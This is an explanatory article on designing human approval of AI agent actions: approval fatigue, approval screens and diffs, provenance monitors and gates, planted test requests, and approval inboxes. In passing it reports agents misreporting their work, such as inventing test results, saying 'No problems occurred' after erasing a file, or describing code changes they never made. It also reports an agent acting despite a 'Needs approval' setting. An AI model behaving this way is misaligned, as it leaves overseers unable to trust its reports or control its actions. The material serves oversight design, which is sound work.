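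In Yan's data, the group that decided everything had a legitimate approval rate of 94 percent and an unsafe approval rate of 40 percent, if all overreach counts as unsafe. That standard is strict because it includes actions many travellers would welcome, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 88 percent of this group approved. By contrast, 21 percent approved a public post that the user was away. People evidently judged how bad an action would be as well as whether they had asked for it.

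Cutting prompts did not improve judgement in this study, as both groups with fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreaching actions. But the session took about eleven minutes and had at most 18 prompts, too few to produce the decline that appeared after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test. The actions also had no real consequences. Assignment was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group, though the result was similar without them.

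Writing rules did not reliably save time over such a short day, and participants in all three groups felt highly in control. A company therefore cannot take its approvers' sense of control as a sign that they are catching bad requests. A rule set to "ask" also leaves somebody to make the decision, so if no payment should ever go to a blocked supplier, the rule should be "never" and the finance lead should not see the request.

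### What software practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues studied how people who use coding agents at work handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. Many looked at one detail, such as the file named in the request (32 percent) or the command or title (25 percent).

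A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Deadlines had the same effect. One participant admitted approving requests without much thought in the rush to finish.

People also described paying more attention when a request looked risky. About 77 percent said they checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent did so when a request was unexpected. More than half said they would never grant an agent full administrator rights. These habits are sensible, but they depend on the request looking risky. A payment to a regular supplier for a familiar amount looks routine even when the account number is new.

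Salerno and colleagues surveyed volunteers, many of whom they reached through professional contacts and social media. The answers are self-reports, and people tend to overrate their own diligence. In the survey, 70 percent said they paid close attention to permissions, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The two studies involved different people and settings, but a gap this large is a reason to measure what approvers do instead of asking them.

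These problems predate AI agents. Salerno and colleagues describe studies which found that people paid limited attention to Android permission screens and understood them poorly, and research which found that people stop noticing security warnings they see repeatedly. Yan cites research which found that reading every privacy notice would be a substantial burden. Studies of browser warnings found that presentation changed how people responded, so better design can help, as can fewer interruptions.

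Repeated approval can also mislead software that learns from it. If the finance lead approves the same supplier twenty times, the software might offer to stop asking for approval, or stop asking without notice. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of a settled preference. Granting a standing permission should therefore be a separate decision, and the screen should show the permission's limits.

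### How often to ask

Makers of agent platforms are moving towards fewer approval prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job in Codex. In response to a consultation by NIST, the US standards agency, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

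In a simulation from *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), the system was less safe when it asked for approval of every action than when it asked about a moderate share of them. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers become less reliable as requests pile up. Whether it applies in practice depends on how quickly real people tire, which the simulation did not measure.

Other researchers accept that approval fatigue is real but want to strengthen the human role. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents overwhelm people with detail, and that people are then blamed for missing something. They want developers to add friction at chosen points and help people regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use.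 *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval while the agent runs. The paper criticises how these prompts work but argues that human participation remains indispensable with current technology.

The two camps disagree mainly about how infrequent requests affect the person approving them. Those who want fewer prompts expect that person to read the remaining ones carefully. Mitchell and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes operators' skill and awareness, leaving them least prepared when they have to step in. A finance lead who sees five invoices a year may no longer know what a normal one looks like. No study described here followed approvers for months, so the evidence cannot settle this disagreement.

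The evidence supports some practical choices. Software should not ask about harmless actions, because those prompts use up people's attention without protecting anything. It should block actions that nobody is allowed to approve. For actions whose danger is visible in the command itself, a classifier is probably a better first check than a tired person. People should decide when a mistake would do serious harm and they can find out something the software cannot.

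For the company in the example, this might mean that rules automatically release payments that match an order and go to an account it has used for a year. Duplicates would never reach a person. A payment to a newly changed account would go to the finance lead, who would see on the screen why it was held and whether anyone had confirmed the change by phone. Someone should still check a sample of the automatically released payments, because the rules will miss some frauds too.

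### Testing approvers with planted requests

Companies can measure their own approvers much as Anthropic measured its testers, by mixing a few harmless requests that look harmful in with the real ones and recording how the approvers respond. Many firms already test their staff similarly with fake phishing emails.

A test request has to be safe whatever the approver does. Swapping the text of a real prompt, as in Anthropic's test, is acceptable in a laboratory but not in a live payment system. The finance lead would be deciding on a real payment from a false display, which is the failure behind the Bybit theft. A test request should have its own stored record, with an invented supplier and invoice. The execution gate keeps a list of test requests and blocks them even after approval. The approval page must not reveal which requests are on the list, and the agent should have no access to the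 list.

Planted requests should resemble the harm the company fears. For invoice 4471, that means a familiar-looking supplier whose account recently changed, since an absurd payment of nine million euros would test very little. A careful approver may well phone the supplier, so a colleague has to answer the number on file and say the account has not changed. Otherwise the test penalises approvers for making the check the company wants.

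Before the test starts, several people should agree on which requests an approver ought to reject, because an unsafe approval rate means little if they disagree about what was unsafe. Turan had a language model, as a stand-in for people, label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

Planted requests measure the unsafe approval rate. A second person can estimate the legitimate approval rate by re-examining the real requests that approvers rejected and a random sample of those they approved. If the company tracks only how many planted frauds people catch, approvers can improve their score by rejecting anything unusual, which delays legitimate payments to suppliers.

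The company must also plant enough requests to get a useful measurement, but not so many that approvers start looking for them. At one planted request for every 50 real ones, a finance lead who decides 1,000 real requests a quarter sees 20 planted ones. If they approve three, the measured rate is 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 38 percent, which is too wide a range to judge one person. If a team approves 30 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 10 to 21 percent.

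A company should store each test result with the time, the device and the number of requests the approver had already decided in that session. It can then see whether its people do worse on phones or after the thirtieth request, and change how often it asks. Approvers should know that tests take place and see the correct answer as soon as they have decided. If someone approves a planted fraudulent request, the company should first check what the screen showed.

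The company can also run the same requests through its automatic check and make its own two-by-two table, showing whether people, the check, both or neither caught each bad request. The most useful number in the table is how many bad requests only people caught. If that number stays near zero over many tests, the prompts are taking up people's time and adding little, and the company should change either what it asks or what it shows.

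## What the approver needs to see

A finance lead can catch a fraudulent payment only if something on the screen gives them a reason to doubt it. Approval screens describe an action in four main ways. The agent's own description is text the model writes about its proposed action. The raw call is the tool name and arguments as the software stored them. A diff compares the current state with the state the action would produce. A consequence statement gives, in one sentence, the combined effect of the pending action and any relevant earlier steps.

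For invoice 4471, the four might read as follows:

| Display | What the finance lead reads | Does it reveal the changed account? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | "Invoice 4471 matches the order. Ready to pay the supplier 18,400 euros." | No |
| Raw call | `pay_invoice`, supplier `S-208`, invoice `4471`, `amount_cents` 1840000, `EUR`, account `DE89370400440532013000` | Only to someone who remembers the old number |
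| Diff | Invoice 4471: open → paid. Payee account: BE68 5390 0754 7034 (last payment) → DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00 (this payment) | Yes |
| Consequence statement | "This payment would send 18,400 euros to an account that replaced the supplier's old one two days ago and has never received money from the company." | Yes, and how recent the change is |

The agent's description is true, but it leaves out the one fact that matters, which is that the account number is new. The raw call is complete, and it is what the execution gate will run, but an approver can't tell from the call alone that the number is new.

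What a diff shows depends on which earlier state the developer chose to compare against. Someone changed the supplier's account two days before the payment, so the payment changes only the invoice's status and some bank balances. A diff of those changes would show "open → paid" but not the change of account. To show that, the developer has to think of comparing the account with the one the company last used to pay that supplier.

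None of the four shows whether the supplier really changed banks, but the last two give the finance lead a reason to phone and ask.

### Commands and their effects

Coding agents often show the user a raw shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the analysis of 290 file-damage reports, identified 31 uninformative prompts, which showed commands instead of their effects on files.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a single file. The approval prompt shows a small program that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and then searches the file for both words. All this changes one line. But `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust project, can read the user's login keys and change their system settings if the project includes a malicious component.

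Asking the agent what happened is not a reliable substitute. In the paper's reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack where the agent's reaction was known, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21 percent recognised the harm, and 11 percent made false claims, such as invented test results. One agent said "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. People are more likely to publish striking failures, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use.

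YoloFS is a filesystem that lets a command run but holds its changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a diff of the files that the command actually created, changed, moved or deleted. Its developers tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command had hidden destructive effects. Claude Code saw the list of changes after each command and undid the damage on its own in eight tasks, but accepted it in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied some source code and then deleted the originals, which Claude Code considered normal. A user could still have rejected the deletion, but no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show how many users would have noticed.

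This approach works for files because the software can discard the held changes. Many databases allow something similar, since a program can make a change inside a transaction, read the result and roll it back. Banks and mail servers don't let software try out a payment or message first, so it has to work out the diff from the stored call and the current records.

### Diffs for five kinds of action

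When an agent edits a text, such as a contract or a program, the diff should mark the words removed and added and show a few unchanged lines around them. Changing a payment term from 30 to 60 days alters one character, which is easy to miss if the screen highlights the whole paragraph. Changes in spacing and layout should be grouped separately, because an agent that reformats a file can produce hundreds of changed lines around the one that matters. The diff should also give the file's full path.

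For a database record, the diff lists each changed field with its old and new value, in words the approver uses. The finance lead can understand "Supplier status: blocked → active" but not "Status: 3 → 7". The diff should also show enough unchanged fields to identify the record, since two suppliers may have almost the same name, and any automatic effects of the change. If the agent proposes to update a supplier's bank account, the finance lead needs to know that payments for four unpaid invoices would then go to the new account.

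For a change to sharing permissions, the diff should name the people who gain or lose access. "Add group finance-all as editor" might let 46 people change a folder, three of them outside contractors. The software has to expand the group, count the files in the folder and its subfolders, and check whether the new editors could share them further. If the agent proposes a link that works for everyone, there are no names to list, so the diff should read "only you → anyone with the link".

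For a bulk deletion, the approver needs to see the total number of records, the complete list and, at the top, any records that differ from the rest. If three of the 200 inactive suppliers from the earlier example still have unpaid invoices, a random sample of ten would miss all three about 86 percent of the time, so the software has to look for them. The approver also needs to know whether a backup exists and how long it will be kept.

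An outgoing message has no earlier state to compare it with, so the display should show everything that would leave the company. This includes the final text, every recipient (including people on BCC and members of mailing lists) and the attachments, which the approver should be able to open. Replies often include the earlier conversation below the new text, and the display should show that too because the recipient will get it. If the approver sent a draft back with comments, the display should mark what the agent has changed since.

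Even a complete preview can leave out where the content came from. The approver may see a table of figures in an attachment without knowing that the agent took them from a file that was supposed to stay inside the company.

### When the harm lies in an earlier step

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* is about this problem. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Partway through, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent copied into the file earlier. The paper calls this a cumulative violation, as distinct from a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited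 recipient, which is recognisable from the call alone.

The paper's answer is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four design principles:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word, so that the approver does not have to remember it.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient from the system's own record, and the system checks again if these change after the review.
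- It gives the combined effect in a consequence statement above the buttons. In the example, this explains that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and that the auditor would receive it.
- It links the statement to the recorded events behind it, which the approver can open, and it shows missing evidence as missing.

The statement does not call the action a violation. The approver has to compare it with the quoted restriction and decide.

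To produce such a statement, the software must know where the file's data came from. A recorder outside the agent logs every tool call with its actual arguments and effects. When the agent writes a file, a tracker gives that file the combined ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. If the agent reads the files $z_1$ to $z_k$ and writes $z'$, and $\mathcal{L}(z)$ stands for all the sources behind a file $z$, the rule is

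$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i)$$

The rule is deliberately cautious: the new file counts as a descendant of the raw invoices even if the agent read them and copied nothing. But a genuine summary of totals also descends from the raw rows, so ancestry alone cannot separate the permitted file from the forbidden one. The tracker therefore also records how the files are connected, for example whether the agent copied a file or derived something from it.

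A monitor then compares the expected effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record of the file's origins is incomplete, perhaps because a tool did not report what it read. Treating these cases as safe would let forbidden data through, and treating them as violations would cause false alarms. In the paper's tests, the execution gate blocked both unknowns and violations. The paper suggests that a real system could instead send the unknowns to a person and state what evidence is missing.

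### The experiment with four screens

The researchers tested the Ledger on 80 volunteers, assigning 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer had two practice rounds and then received 12 requests. Half of the requests were harmful. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request. This produced 960 decisions, 240 for each screen.

The first screen was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all events. The Ledger contained the same facts as the log but arranged them according to the four principles.

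| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the conventional prompt. Adding the extra facts, without arranging them into a consequence statement, accounted for 22.5 of those points. This is good evidence against the bare prompts that many products use.

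The evidence for the Ledger's arrangement is weaker. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. Under their statistical model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true effect lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8. The Ledger may well be better than a log but may also make no difference. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

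The extra caution also led participants to approve fewer legitimate requests, down from 91.7 to 85.8 percent. They decided about five seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, but took twice as long as with the conventional prompt. They found both the Ledger and the log much more demanding than the prompt.

The Ledger also failed in some of the cases it was made for. Its users approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 29 of 80 for users of the log. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short for data that has passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation, neither of which they have tested yet. Ledger users even approved 7 of 40 local violations, which they could have recognised from the call itself.

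### The same rates when harm is rare

Suppose a company handles 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and its approvers have exactly the rates from the experiment:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved (of 10) | Acceptable requests rejected (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 5.5 | 83 |
| Exact arguments | 4.3 | 99 |
| Chronological log | 3.3 | 124 |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 |

Replacing the conventional prompt with the Ledger would stop about three more harmful actions but also reject about 58 more acceptable ones. If each harmful action were a lost payment of 18,400 euros, the switch would be worthwhile as long as each wrongly rejected payment cost the company less than about 980 euros. Paying a day late usually costs far less than that. For an agent that only files documents, the extra rejections could easily cost more than the errors they prevent. Approvers would also spend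 roughly nine hours deciding instead of four and a half, if every decision took the median time.

These rates may not carry over to a real company. Half the requests in the study were harmful, and people who keep seeing harmful requests have good reason to be suspicious. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, approvers would probably reject fewer acceptable payments and approve more fraudulent ones. Anthropic's testers, who saw a single planted command among ordinary ones, approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands. Their task and screen were different, but the result suggests how far the unsafe approval rate could rise.

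The participants were also unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. They had no money or job at stake and did not know the suppliers or colleagues in the scenarios, so a finance lead might do better. But 12 decisions in about 20 minutes are too few to cause approval fatigue, which would make a finance lead do worse. The ranking of the four screens is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

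### Whether software can find the consequences

The volunteers saw correct consequence statements. A real system has to work out the consequences itself, and the researchers tested this separately, without human approvers. They ran two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, through attack scenarios with the execution gate off and on.

With the gate off, the two agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. With the gate on, they did so in 6 and 7. The gate also stopped some legitimate work, reducing the number of harmless runs completed, out of 120, from 104 to 100 for one agent and from 110 to 106 for the other.

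The researchers also checked the monitor on 120 prepared violations. It caught 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alerts on 120 harmless cases. At these rates, if only 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, the monitor would flag about nine of them along with 41 harmless requests, so fewer than one alert in five would be real.

Most of the monitor's performance came from the record of earlier steps. The full version recognised 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without that record. Without the user's restriction, it recognised 30 and raised three times as many false alerts as the full version. General warnings about "sensitive" actions are therefore a poor substitute for recording what the user forbade.

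Results were much worse when the record had gaps. With access to only part of the agent's activity, the monitor recognised 51 of the 80, and only 76.7 percent of harmless runs finished because the gate blocked unknowns. A company whose tools don't report what they read and write should expect results closer to these. The test reused 24 attack scenarios many times, so it covers less variety than the number of runs suggests.

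When the monitor misses a violation, the approver sees no warning. Nobody has yet measured what people do when a consequence statement is incomplete or wrong, and the researchers say this needs to be studied next.

### Faster reviews and false confidence

Earlier experiments give a reason to worry about that. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of a web-browsing agent. The agent belonged to Magentic-UI, a research system that displays a trace, which is a list of the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots.

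Twelve people first used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate, which only three participants noticed.

A second group of twelve tried three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognised 39 percent of the wrong answers. With a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65 percent. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

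The researchers then combined the checklist with the trace and compared this display with the ordinary trace alone. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

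Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they were wrong. With only twelve participants, these results are uncertain. The interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence when wrong only just excludes it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks in the checklist. The ticks were based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent mistakenly reported meeting it. In the Ledger experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the Ledger than with the log. The Ledger took its facts from a recorder instead of the agent and gave no verdict. This might explain the difference, although the two studies differed in many other ways; for example, one involved pending actions and the other finished answers.

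Designers should be careful with ticks and words such as "verified", because they don't show what was checked. On invoice 4471, a green tick beside "supplier details" could mean that somebody phoned the supplier, or only that the account number has the right number of digits. The finance lead can check a specific statement such as "account differs from the last payment".

### Who writes the summary

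The easiest way to fill an approval screen is to let the agent describe its own action. The description will usually be right. Coding agents also describe their changes for human reviewers, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that the descriptions generally match the edits.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents with the actual changes. They found a clear mismatch in 406, or 1.7 percent, with rates ranging from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. They also classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand. In 45 percent of these, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made, and in 22 percent it left out significant changes.

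The 1.7 percent is a rough figure. Gong and colleagues used an automatic measure that checks, for example, whether a description that mentions tests comes with changes to test files. In 600 pull requests that they also judged themselves, it found only 55 percent of the mismatches. A measure of this kind would also miss one wrong account number in an otherwise accurate description.

Agents also seem to be weakest at combining several changes into one coherent summary, the task that matters most for a consequence statement. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), they struggle with this and people do it better, although agents describe single changes precisely. Hostile content that an agent reads while it works can also shape what it writes about its own actions.

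For these reasons, code should fill in the critical fields from the stored action. These fields determine what happens and to whom, such as the amount, account, recipient, file or permission. If the agent wrote them instead, an error could mislead the finance lead, as the false display misled Bybit's signers.

The code that displays the fields needs some care as well:

- It should show account numbers and addresses in full, because two different values can have the same beginning and end.
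- It should look up names in the company's own records and keep the original identifier beside them.
- It should display every argument, including any that the developer did not expect. A template written for six fields would hide a seventh that sends a copy of the message to somebody else.
- If a required value is missing, it should disable the approve button instead of leaving a blank.

The same code can write many consequence statements by filling in the amount, the account and the date of the last change in a fixed sentence. Like the Ledger's monitor, this needs no further calls to a language model. Fixed sentences are dull, and they cover only the situations a developer has thought of. For unusual actions, a second model could write the summary from the stored record. This avoids relying on the agent's account of what it is doing, but the second model can also make mistakes, so its summary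 should link to the evidence and never replace the critical fields.

The agent's own explanation is still useful because it may give the reason for an action, which the call does not. It belongs below the recorded facts, in plain text and labeled as the agent's.

Settings need accurate wording too. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a permission to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The call was marked as not requiring approval, and Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users could not require Claude to ask every time. The product may have changed since, but a user who reads "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked each time.

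### A screen for invoice 4471

An approval screen for the finance lead could look like this:

```text
PAY SUPPLIER S-208                                 Request req-812

Company rule   "Confirm a new bank account by telephone before
               the first payment."

Effect         This payment would send 18,400.00 EUR to an account
               that replaced the supplier's old one two days ago and
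               has never received money from the company.

Account        BE68 5390 0754 7034           (last payment)
               DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00   (this payment)
Invoice 4471   open -> paid
Phone check    No record found
Undo           Recall request to the bank; success not guaranteed

Agent's note   "Invoice matches the order."

[ Reject ]     [ Pay 18,400.00 EUR to the new account ]
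```

The rule comes first because the finance lead will judge the effect against it. The wording "No record found" matches how the Ledger treats missing evidence. Somebody may have phoned the supplier and forgotten to record it, so the screen should not show that nobody called. Tapping that line could open the phone number the supplier had before the bank details changed, since a fraudster may have supplied a new number too.

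Salerno and colleagues concluded that users care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The line about undoing the payment addresses the second concern. The request number helps with the third, because the finance lead can use it to find the stored action and the decision later.

The approve button shows the amount and the new account, so even someone who skips the rest sees the unusual part. If only the first few lines fit above the buttons on a phone, they should show the effect of the action and the two account numbers.

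## The inbox where requests wait

An approval inbox lists every approval request that still needs a decision. When the finance lead gets off the train, they should find invoice 4471 there along with everything else that needs an answer, even if no email or phone alert reached them. A notification only points to an entry in this list. In a chat thread, newer messages soon push a request from Monday out of view.

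The safest way to keep the list complete is to compute it from the stored requests whenever someone opens it. DBOS's *Agent Inbox*, sample code from a maker of workflow software, builds its lists by searching stored runs by status. Its "denied" list contains every run that ended in an error, so a crash would presumably look like a refusal. Cloudflare's sample keeps a separate list of pending approvals. It removes an entry when someone approves or rejects the request but not when the request times out, so approvers could see requests they can no longer answer.

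### From Slack to an inbox, and partly back

LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, first ran its email assistant through the chat service Slack, where the assistant asked questions and its user replied in the thread. LangChain's *UX for Agents, Part 2* already suggested an interface more like a customer support dashboard, which would show every request for help and its priority.

Chase, who runs LangChain, later explained why the company moved from Slack to an inbox. Slack was good at getting people's attention because they already worked in it, but unanswered messages piled up, channels were hard to navigate, and people could do little except type. The new inbox borrowed from email and support ticket systems, and as a separate application it had room for panels and buttons. In January 2025 it sorted requests only by time and served a single user.

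LangChain has since brought approvals back into Slack. Since June 2026, agents built with its Fleet product have posted a notice in the original thread when they pause, with a link back to the agent, according to the *LangSmith Fleet changelog*. *Essentials*, LangChain's guide to Fleet, also describes approve and deny buttons in the thread. This is compatible with Chase's reasons for leaving Slack, because Slack can alert people while the list of requests is kept elsewhere.

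Fleet's own inbox is a weaker substitute for that list. It shows all conversations with a single agent, so an approver with six agents would have to check six inboxes. Opening a chat also marks it as read, whether or not the person decides anything.

Chase distinguishes three kinds of message from his assistant. It might notify him of a contract that only he can sign, ask whether he wants to attend a conference, or give him something to review, such as a drafted email. Only the review is an approval request. The inbox should count the three kinds separately. Otherwise, the finance lead might see "12 waiting" when nine of those are notices that need no answer.

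### The Agent Inbox format

LangChain's *Agent Inbox* defines a simple format for requests. Invoice 4471 would look like this:

```json
{
  "action_request": {
    "action": "pay_invoice",
    "args": {
      "supplier": "S-208",
      "invoice": "4471",
      "amount_cents": 1840000,
      "currency": "EUR",
      "account": "DE89370400440532013000"
    }
  },
  "config": {
    "allow_accept": true,
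    "allow_edit": false,
    "allow_respond": true,
    "allow_ignore": false
  },
  "description": "The supplier's account changed two days ago."
}
```

`action_request` holds the proposed action. Its `action` field is the name the inbox shows as the heading, and `args` contains the arguments. The four switches in `config` determine which responses the approver can give. `description` is optional text with context or instructions, and the developer decides whether code or the model writes it.

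The editing switch covers the whole action, so a developer can't let the finance lead reduce the amount while keeping the account fixed. The safe choice for payments is to turn editing off. The format also has no field for a deadline, an approver or the harm a mistake would do, so the software has to store these elsewhere before it can sort or route requests.

The inbox sends the response back, and the developer's code decides what it means for the waiting agent. LangChain's 2025 documentation includes a sample wrapper that can add approval to any tool:

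| Response | What the inbox returns | What the sample wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The action and its arguments | Runs the tool and gives the agent the result |
| Edit | The action with changed arguments | Runs the changed action and gives the agent the result, without mentioning the edit |
| Respond | A piece of text | Skips the tool and gives the agent the text as the tool's result |
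| Ignore | An empty value | Raises an error |

Edited values come back as text, so a new amount of 840000 cents becomes `"840000"`. The software has to convert it back to a number before computing the action fingerprint, or the gate will treat the same payment as two different ones.

Using "Respond" to refuse a request is risky. If the finance lead types "phone the supplier first", the agent receives that sentence as the payment tool's output and may conclude that the payment went through. The meaning of "Ignore" is even less clear. LangChain's reference says it skips the current step, but the sample wrapper fails when it receives it. An approver might also press it to mean "not now". For a payment, the finance lead should either reject the request or leave it open.

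### What LangChain has changed

LangChain's current documentation lists four decisions: approve, edit, reject and respond. It no longer includes "ignore". When a person rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and the model receives an error with the person's reason or, if they give none, a default instruction not to retry the same call unless the user asks. "Respond" is now for tools that exist only to ask a person something, and LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action. After an edit, the model also receives a note with the call that actually ran.

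The software can now pause in two ways. In the default batched mode, one interruption lists all the calls in a model's turn that need review, and the answers must come back in the same order. An inbox that sorted the calls by harm and returned the answers in that order would attach decisions to the wrong actions. If the finance lead rejected invoice 4471, the rejection could go to another call and the invoice could be approved. In per-call mode, each call has its own identifier and takes its own answer. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default.

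In per-call mode, if someone sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again runs the tools a second time. A gate that records the start of each action, as described earlier, would block the second run.

Rules that decide whether a call needs approval can also cause errors. The software runs the rule again when the agent resumes, and LangChain tells developers that the rule must give the same result both times. Suppose a rule requires approval for payments to accounts that changed within the past seven days. The agent requests payment of invoice 4471 two days after the account changed, and the finance lead rejects it six days later. The change is now eight days old, so the rule no longer requires approval, and the software ignores the rejection and makes the payment. Developers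 should store the rule's first result with the request.

### Order and grouping

An inbox sorted by arrival puts the finance lead's attention wherever the agent happened to start. Harm from delay is a better basis for the order. Suppose four requests are open at 9:00:

| Request | Decide by | Harm from delay | Harm from a wrong approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a delivery slot | 9:20 today | Goods arrive a day late | A small fee |
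| Release a customer's blocked order | 9:30 today | The customer's factory stops | The company may never be paid |
| Pay invoice 4471 | Noon on Friday | A late fee | 18,400 euros lost |
| Delete 200 inactive suppliers | End of the month | None | Lost records |

Sorting by deadline works as long as the approver has time for everything. If the finance lead can make only one decision before 9:30, the customer's order should go first, even though the delivery slot has the earlier deadline. Every request also needs a deadline, because without one the deletion might stay at the bottom of the inbox forever.

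The more harm a wrong approval could do, the more closely the approver should have to check the request, and requests that could do serious harm should not be left until the end of a long session. Invoice 4471 can wait until Friday, but the finance lead has to reach the supplier by phone before then, so the list should show that the request needs a call.

Code should set the deadline and the harm level from company records. If the agent set them, a fraudster who wrote "pay today or we stop deliveries" could move an invoice to the top and hurry the person checking it.

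Grouping similar requests saves the approver from switching between tasks. It can also reveal fraud that is invisible in a single request. If the inbox groups payments to suppliers whose bank details recently changed, the finance lead may notice that three unrelated suppliers now use the same account.

### Who receives the request

A request should go to the person who is accountable for the outcome and can judge the request. For invoice 4471 that is the finance lead, even if a buyer started the agent. The buyer, who may know the supplier better, can add a comment. Whoever entered the new bank details should not approve the payment. The agent should not influence the routing, because it could then pick the most lenient approver.

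Each request also needs to be assigned to one named person. If five people share an inbox of unassigned requests, each can assume that somebody else is handling a difficult request.

The finance lead can name a deputy in advance to cover absences. The software should store when the delegation starts and ends, which types of request it covers and the maximum amount. The deputy decides under their own name and login, so the log shows who made the decision. They can't pass the delegation on or approve an action they initiated.

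When an action needs two signatures, a deputy might sign once for themselves and once for the finance lead. Cloudflare's multi-approver sample prevents this by refusing a second approval from the same user, but only if the software records the deputy's own identity for both approvals.

### When nobody answers

A reminder may be enough if the finance lead was in a meeting. Escalation passes the request to someone else who can decide, and it has to happen while the request is still open. One of Cloudflare's examples gets this wrong. When the wait expires, it reports that it is escalating to a manager and then stops with an error, which leaves the manager nothing to approve.

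For invoice 4471, the software could remind the finance lead after four hours, add the deputy the next morning and alert the head of finance on Thursday. Each of them should see the same screen, and the first decision counts. A manager who knows nothing about the supplier is a poor choice of approver, however senior, because they will probably approve or reject the request without checking it.

If the deadline passes without a decision, the software should cancel the action. The approver may be asleep or may never have received the notice, so a missing reply doesn't show whether the payment is genuine. If silence counted as approval, a fraudster would only have to send the invoice during a holiday, and a faulty agent could flood the inbox and have its requests approved when they expired.

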